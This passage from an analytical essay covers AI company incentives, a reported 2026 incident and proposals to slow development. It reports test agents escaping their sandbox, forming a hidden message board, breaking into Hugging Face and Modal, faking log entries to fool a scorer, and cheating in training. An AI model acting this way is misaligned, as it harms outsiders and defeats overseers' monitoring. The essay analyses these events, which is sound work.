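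The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI can't lower its safeguards merely because a rival might overtake it, and it can't go below the rival's level. But it also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival can influence that decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

The reasoning is easiest to defend for misuse. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a biological weapon, and each tries every available model. Three careful companies each block 99% of them, a careless company blocks half, and one company's success doesn't affect another's. The number who get help somewhere is

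1,000 × (1 − 0.99³ × 0.5) ≈ 515

| Safeguards | People who get help |
|---|---|
| Three careful companies only | 30 |
| One of the three relaxes from 99% to 90% | 118 |
| Three careful companies and the careless one | 515 |
| One of the three relaxes to 90% | 559 |
| All three relax to 90% | 635 |

Relaxing one set of safeguards would quadruple the number of people who get help if the careless company didn't exist, but would add less than a tenth if it did. OpenAI might not consider that a meaningful increase, and each of the other careful companies could reason the same way. If all three relaxed their safeguards, they would add about 120 people, nearly a quarter more, though they would still be far more protective than the careless company.

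OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective prevents it from having weaker safeguards than the least careful developer, but also makes that developer the standard for comparison. If that developer blocked only a tenth of requests, the others could relax their safeguards much further and still meet the condition.

The argument that a careless rival makes a company's safeguards less valuable is much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. A person refused by one chatbot can try another, so a refusal prevents less misuse when a rival is careless. But a rival's misaligned model doesn't make a company's own misaligned model any less dangerous. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, almost double. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their rules about rivals to misalignment as well as misuse.

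### The Pentagon's demand

Customers can also punish a company for limiting how they use its models. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than alignment, since even a perfectly aligned model could carry out surveillance as its developer and user intended. The case is still relevant because it tests whether a company can keep a costly restriction when a very large buyer objects.

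Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth designated Claude a significant supply chain risk. The department had to remove Claude within 180 days.

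Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. On September 25 it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk.

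On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, but Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

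The courts' first disagreement, in April, left Anthropic unable to win Pentagon contracts but still able to work for other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon (MeriTalk). Anthropic's executives warned that lost sales and harm to its reputation might cost it billions (CGTN, 2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whatever the courts decide.

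So far the loss hasn't stopped Anthropic growing. Its revenue kept rising quickly, and its record share sale went ahead while the case was still open. Its strong models probably helped. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes how, in May, government lawyers were defending the designation while officials were working out how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats. A developer with a weaker model, or one that depended on military contracts, would have had more to lose by refusing.

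## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what it cost

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it was a customer and could withdraw its contracts. People who do no business with an AI company usually have no such power over it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a real case of the same fault as in the invented example of the shop owner's agent that broke into a supplier's computers.

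### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to turn that flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it from reaching the internet or other agents. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

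Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the test creators' estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that a shared service that supplied them with software also let them leave notes for one another, and that flaws in it let them reach the internet.

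OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were running out of time and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

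On July 10 an agent found access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used keys like these and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

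The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the hidden text, because they had worked out how the test generates it. But they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they kept looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the text.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

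Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The table lists them with the later events.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's importance |
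| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the shared service until it crashed, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
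| July 19 | An alert exposed agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face a day later |

The repair in early July closed the routes the agents had used, but the models still tended to look for new ones. By July 8 they were back on the internet and had built another message board.

Hugging Face cut off the last of the agents on July 13, six days before an alert led OpenAI to them. Most had stopped the day before, for reasons METR couldn't determine. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role on July 21.

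OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but it had not applied them to this test. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying what these agents had done.

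### Why this was misalignment

Misuse requires a person who wants the harm, and nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ordinary software faults contributed, including flaws in the shared service and tasks that were broken by mistake, but they don't explain why the agents looked for flaws in other people's computers.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. METR found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, then joined it because they thought it would help the group cheat. A few refused to take part. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission.

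OpenAI traces much of this behavior to training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and got a high score. In another, an agent had to make a post show a particular time, using a tool that couldn't set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also got a high score. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

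A simple calculation shows why scoring only success has this effect. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 point and an honest report that the task can't be done earns s points. Cheating works with probability c, and an honest attempt at a hard but possible task works with probability p. Training then favors

stopping over cheating if s > c

honest effort over stopping if p > s

If stopping earns no reward, cheating is better than stopping whenever it has any chance of working. If cheating works 5% of the time and honest effort 10%, a reward for stopping (s) of, say, 0.07 gives the right incentives. But if a more capable model can cheat successfully 30% of the time, s would have to be above 0.30 and below 0.10, which is impossible. The developer must then either catch more of the cheating, which lowers its success rate (c), or work out which tasks are broken and reward stopping only on those.

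OpenAI says it is doing both, but a broken task is hard to tell from a very difficult one. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely than a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Commercial demand adds to the difficulty because customers pay for agents that keep working on hard problems. OpenAI calls this persistence crucial for complex tasks. It also found that the longer agents were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

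### Where the investigators differ

OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already sure their tasks had no solution. The accounts differ in emphasis, since OpenAI also describes attempts to fool the scorer, but the difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would stop agents from copying them, but not from trying to fool the scorer.

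The agents had also begun to falsify records of their actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them from small trials. As far as METR could tell, the entries were aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the limits of their work. Those limits excluded how the behavior arose in training, so the explanation based on rewards comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

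### Who paid

OpenAI's most visible expense was the investigation. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the inquiry's computing cost at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also locked away the research model, stopped work on models derived from it, moved staff to security and alignment, and delayed some of its frontier research.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the operation and availability of its products, and work on those products continued.

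Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its passwords and keys, and hire outside investigators. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their own keys. When its staff gave commercial AI models records of the attack to analyze, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

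The incident also affected other outsiders. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the intrusion. JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared service, had to fix the flaws the agents had found.

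These are external costs, and a lawsuit could in principle make OpenAI bear them. The usual obstacles to suing are small here, because OpenAI has published the cause and could easily pay. But Hugging Face may not want to sue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing "there was no malicious intent". Hugging Face may also prefer to stay on good terms with OpenAI, one of its customers.

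### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and separately put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run had still not started on August 26. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

The incident was only one reason for this. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating measures what a model can do, so it doesn't mean that Astra was misaligned. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but another model from the same family broke into OpenAI's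 own systems on July 19.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so the incident accounts for only part of this cost.

OpenAI's researchers kept working during the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Some researchers may have run more small experiments because the large ones had stopped.

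### Whether the market punished OpenAI

Customers had little reason to leave OpenAI over the incident. They hadn't lost data or service, and the models they used had protections that the test lacked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100.

That reduction reflects well on the products, but it also shows that OpenAI gave its strongest protections to its customers, while Hugging Face was exposed to models running without them. The travel agencies in the earlier chatbot example protected themselves and neglected the hotels for the same reason. OpenAI did need to turn off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it could have monitored their reasoning during the test.

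OpenAI's later sales would be a poor measure of how much the attack hurt its business. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 44 days after admitting its models' role in the attack, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its most capable broadly released model. Customers attracted by Astra could easily outnumber any who left over the attack. Share price can't serve as a measure either, because OpenAI isn't publicly traded.

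OpenAI also faced pressure from executives at other AI companies, who demanded details of the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. It had a strong reason to look careful because it was asking the US government to approve the release of its most powerful model, according to Axios. Some customers had to wait for Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, which initially went only to a group of testers, but the reason was what the model could do, not the break-in.

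### The smaller incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three less severe incidents in the same month. Its Claude models already had internet access by mistake, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox.

Anthropic blamed two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both also fit the OpenAI agent that noticed it was probably acting without permission and continued anyway. METR mentions that agents from other companies have also built unauthorized message boards. The problem is therefore probably not specific to OpenAI's training.

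Anthropic suffered no visible commercial harm either. Its revenue rose 47% in the quarter when it disclosed the incidents. Revenue might have risen faster without them, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

### Whether companies learn in time

An optimist can point to how much OpenAI changed. In June, staff who saw a warning let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken. By December, its GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, though the results can't show how much of that came from what OpenAI learned from the events of July.

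OpenAI also spent far more than the incident itself would justify. A 20% monitoring overhead costs $200 million for every $1 billion of computing monitored, more than 13 times the highest estimate of the investigation's cost. This spending is consistent with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot".

A company that judged danger only by its past losses would spend much less. Suppose small incidents cost such a company $50 million a year, and there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from the disaster is

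0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Monitoring that costs $100 million a year and halves both risks would reduce expected annual losses by $25 million for small incidents and $500 million for the disaster, so it is clearly worth buying. But there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without the disaster (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99), so the company's accounts would probably show only the $25 million annual saving. Even if the company foresaw the disaster, it could lose no more than its own value.

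Small failures can teach a company about larger ones that have the same cause. The July incident probably shares its cause with more serious failures, because an agent that ignores its limits to pass a test might also ignore them when more is at stake. But OpenAI had several earlier chances to learn this. Each time, it continued the tests or repaired only the software, and it changed its rules only after another company had been hacked.

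OpenAI had also learned from a different failure, but that did not prevent this one. On July 20, the day it connected its agents to the break-in, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The paper describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures.

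The July incident was also unusually easy to learn from because the agents crashed a server, wrote down their plans and attacked a company that was good at detecting intruders. OpenAI's new defenses depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which is harder with its newer models. If a later model falsified its records to deceive people instead of a scorer, its developer might not get to study a small failure before a large one happened.

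Other companies can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. OpenAI published a detailed technical account and let METR publish its own, but no rule required OpenAI to invite METR. METR's investigators admitted that they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their edits. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents.

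Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, drew a wider lesson in August, telling reporters that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating a slowdown. Safety experts had called for such tools in a public letter after the attack.

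## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

By the end of November 2026, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed that AI companies slow down together. If every company slowed down at the same time, none would lose its place in the market by being careful.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic had raised the idea on June 4 in a research report, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company warned that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause for a time.

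Amodei turned this into a plan in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons for acting now were recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than those agents, could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

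1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer lets in a team from an organisation such as METR. The team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democratic countries.** Frontier developers in these countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help because it is legally difficult.
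3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason to think that slowing development for a year would be more useful now than it was then. But the models of 2028 should teach researchers even more, so the same reasoning could always justify postponing the slowdown. To answer this, Amodei has to argue that the danger is now growing faster than the benefit of postponing, which nobody can check in advance.

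People also mean different things by pacing. Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. A company that finished its safety work in a week would meet this definition without slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives in a country or in the world.

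### The White House accord

Rival executives welcomed parts of the plan. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for new legal protection. He and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control.

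| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's developers and security staff | Monitor capability and alignment during training and use, and make sure models don't break into other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the first layer works and that someone fixes the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
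| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure the company acts on them |

An internal team that checked OpenAI's controls might have noticed, before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company's monitors didn't cover the test.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. All of these commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, so regulators can't use it to punish a company that abandons one of the layers. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

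The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg emphasized the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. That need gives companies a commercial reason to accept audits, since people buy more of what they trust, but no reason to accept a limit on how fast they develop AI, and the accord doesn't set one.

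### Why competition law matters

Eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can harm buyers much as an agreement to raise prices does. Suppose that 10 million subscribers would each have valued a newer model at $5 a month more than the old one, and that companies agree to hold it back for three months. The subscribers lose

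10 million × $5 × 3 = $150 million

Successful plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, here $450 million.

Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said led to unsafe buildings. The court held that the danger of competition itself can't justify such a ban. AI companies might distinguish their case, for example by showing that a joint safety standard improves the product, but they would be taking a risk. A president's approval doesn't remove this risk, because in 1940 the court also rejected oil companies' defense that officials had tacitly approved their agreement.

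The legal difficulty arises when competitors promise each other that they will wait. A company can still delay its own model, and a rival can decide to do the same without any agreement between them. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down.

Amodei had therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who responded to its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could also protect talks about prices or customers that have nothing to do with safety. Guidance is easier to limit, since the Justice Department can review a particular plan and say whether it intends to challenge it. But subscribers could still sue, so a company would still be taking some risk.

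### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* two steps that Anthropic would take on its own. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. The wording allows Anthropic to use the new model for safety research during the wait.

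These steps go beyond the October prospectus, in which Mowshowitz read Anthropic as willing to accept only embedded evaluators on its own. They are modest, however, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time. Amodei said the wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their forecasting model to predict that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company can use any better methods it has found when training begins.

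The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. The table gives the median delays, which are very uncertain. The figures assume that the waiting period applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
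| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14 days are almost worthless. After the first essay, he compared the AI industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be suggesting a speed of about 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 85 km/h would have been more accurate, though he thinks the driver should stop the car.

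Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. One 14-day wait per generation would add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Lifland is more positive and calls the 14 days "non-negligible", partly because Anthropic will get practice at waiting. That practice might be worth more than the delay itself. A company that has never withheld a model from its own researchers doesn't know which of them will need exceptions, how to enforce the rule, or what it loses by waiting.

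Investors didn't appear to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh. One morning's price has many possible causes, but the rise counts against the idea that shareholders punish any delay. It is also consistent with shareholders agreeing with Lifland that six weeks was too short to matter.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman want companies to adopt shared limits on superintelligent AI and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before raising those limits. The limits could also rise as people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

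Setting a limit requires a number, and eight days earlier *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and it predicts well when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

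Suppose a line of computer code has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The usual measure is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4) / 4 ≈ 0.80

perplexity = e^0.80 ≈ 2.2

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 50% instead of 25%, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.63. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and lower is better.

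OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms as in the example.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
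| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

Differences that look small separate the chatbot in the first row, which could hold a fluent conversation, from the model in the third, which resolved open problems in mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on a first value and not go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. They would then move to the next value.

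The figures also show why he thinks the matter is urgent. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

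OpenAI gave up some competitive advantage by publishing the figures, because they show competitors how its research is going. Pachocki admits this but writes that the need for shared safety measures outweighs it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time.

### Kaplan's objections

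Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the essay and publishing Anthropic's own curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning.

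oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses for OpenAI's models. The capability index is Anthropic's own, and higher is better.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

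Kaplan also argues that companies could change the number without changing what their models can do, by adjusting the training or the format of the test. For example, a company close to the limit might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. Leaving out the code would raise the model's loss on a test made of code.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face incident supports his objection, since OpenAI traced much of its agents' behavior to reinforcement learning. A limit meant to give researchers more time to work on alignment could therefore encourage the kind of training that most needs that work.

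A practical obstacle is also that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.80 at Anthropic, and outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall. A shared test would solve this, but once its text leaked into a company's training data, that company's loss on the test would be misleadingly low.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief notes that he also brings in outside evaluators, whom neither of OpenAI's essays mentions.

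His objections are convincing against perplexity as the only limit but weaker against using it as one of several. Even an imperfect number has advantages over a general promise to be careful. Perplexity is routinely measured, and a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. Each company has a reason to prefer whichever measure puts its own models furthest from the limit, so it would be better if somebody else chose the measure.

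### What a company can do without rivals or a law

The proposals differ in how much cooperation they need.

| Step | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Admit embedded evaluators | One company | It gives up some secrecy but little speed |
| Publish loss figures | One company | Rivals learn something, but the company can keep working |
| Delay a model by a few weeks | One company | The cost is small compared with a typical lead |
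| Delay a model by many months | Rivals | A company that waits alone falls behind |
| Keep to a common capability limit | Rivals, and protection from antitrust suits | It works only if competitors promise one another to stop |
| Make every company wait 60–90 days | A law | Companies that don't want to wait would not join |
| Block a dangerous model | A law | Only a government can overrule the developer |
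| Slow development worldwide | An agreement between governments | American law doesn't bind Chinese companies |

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The 60–90 day wait would apply to everyone, and an agency could extend it considerably. Finally, the law would bar companies from training or using models above certain capability levels until their safety and security had improved to match.

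Lifland supports the first three and likes the idea of a wait, but he would replace the last element with a limit on how much computing power companies may use for AI research. He believes regulators can count chips but can't yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough. His limit has the opposite weakness to Pachocki's measure, because a company that finds more efficient methods can do more research within the same limit.

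Amodei also wants the law to set a minimum that individual states may exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points and, like him, thinks regulation is needed in addition to liability. A lawsuit can make a company pay for a break-in after it happens, but nobody can sue a company just for making a catastrophe more likely.

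### Whether pacing protects the companies that propose it

Some people suspect that the companies want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the regulated company. Anthropic's June report encouraged these suspicions because it came only days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the report was a genuine call to slow down.

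Smaller developers had another reason to be suspicious. In August the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. It puts them at a disadvantage to the companies that attended, because they can't easily prepare for rules they haven't read.

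The charge is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. Suppose evaluators, audits and reports cost $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million a year by selling a cheap open model, whose weights anyone can download. The startup might have to close, and its customers would then have to pay more for a model from one of the large companies.

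The usual reply is to exempt models that are well behind the frontier. A startup with a cheap model would then not have to comply until it caught up. A speed limit also works against the leaders, because they have to wait while others continue. If a frontier developer is eight months ahead of an open model and waits three months, its lead falls to five. A company that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive paperwork and no speed limit.

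This reply doesn't work for an open model that reaches the frontier. Its developer can't enforce a waiting period on people who have downloaded the weights, since any of them can start using the model for AI research the same day. A law would have to apply before release, which would take away much of what makes open models useful. Safety and the interests of the large closed companies then coincide, and outsiders can't tell from the rule alone which motive led to it.

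### Who should decide the pace

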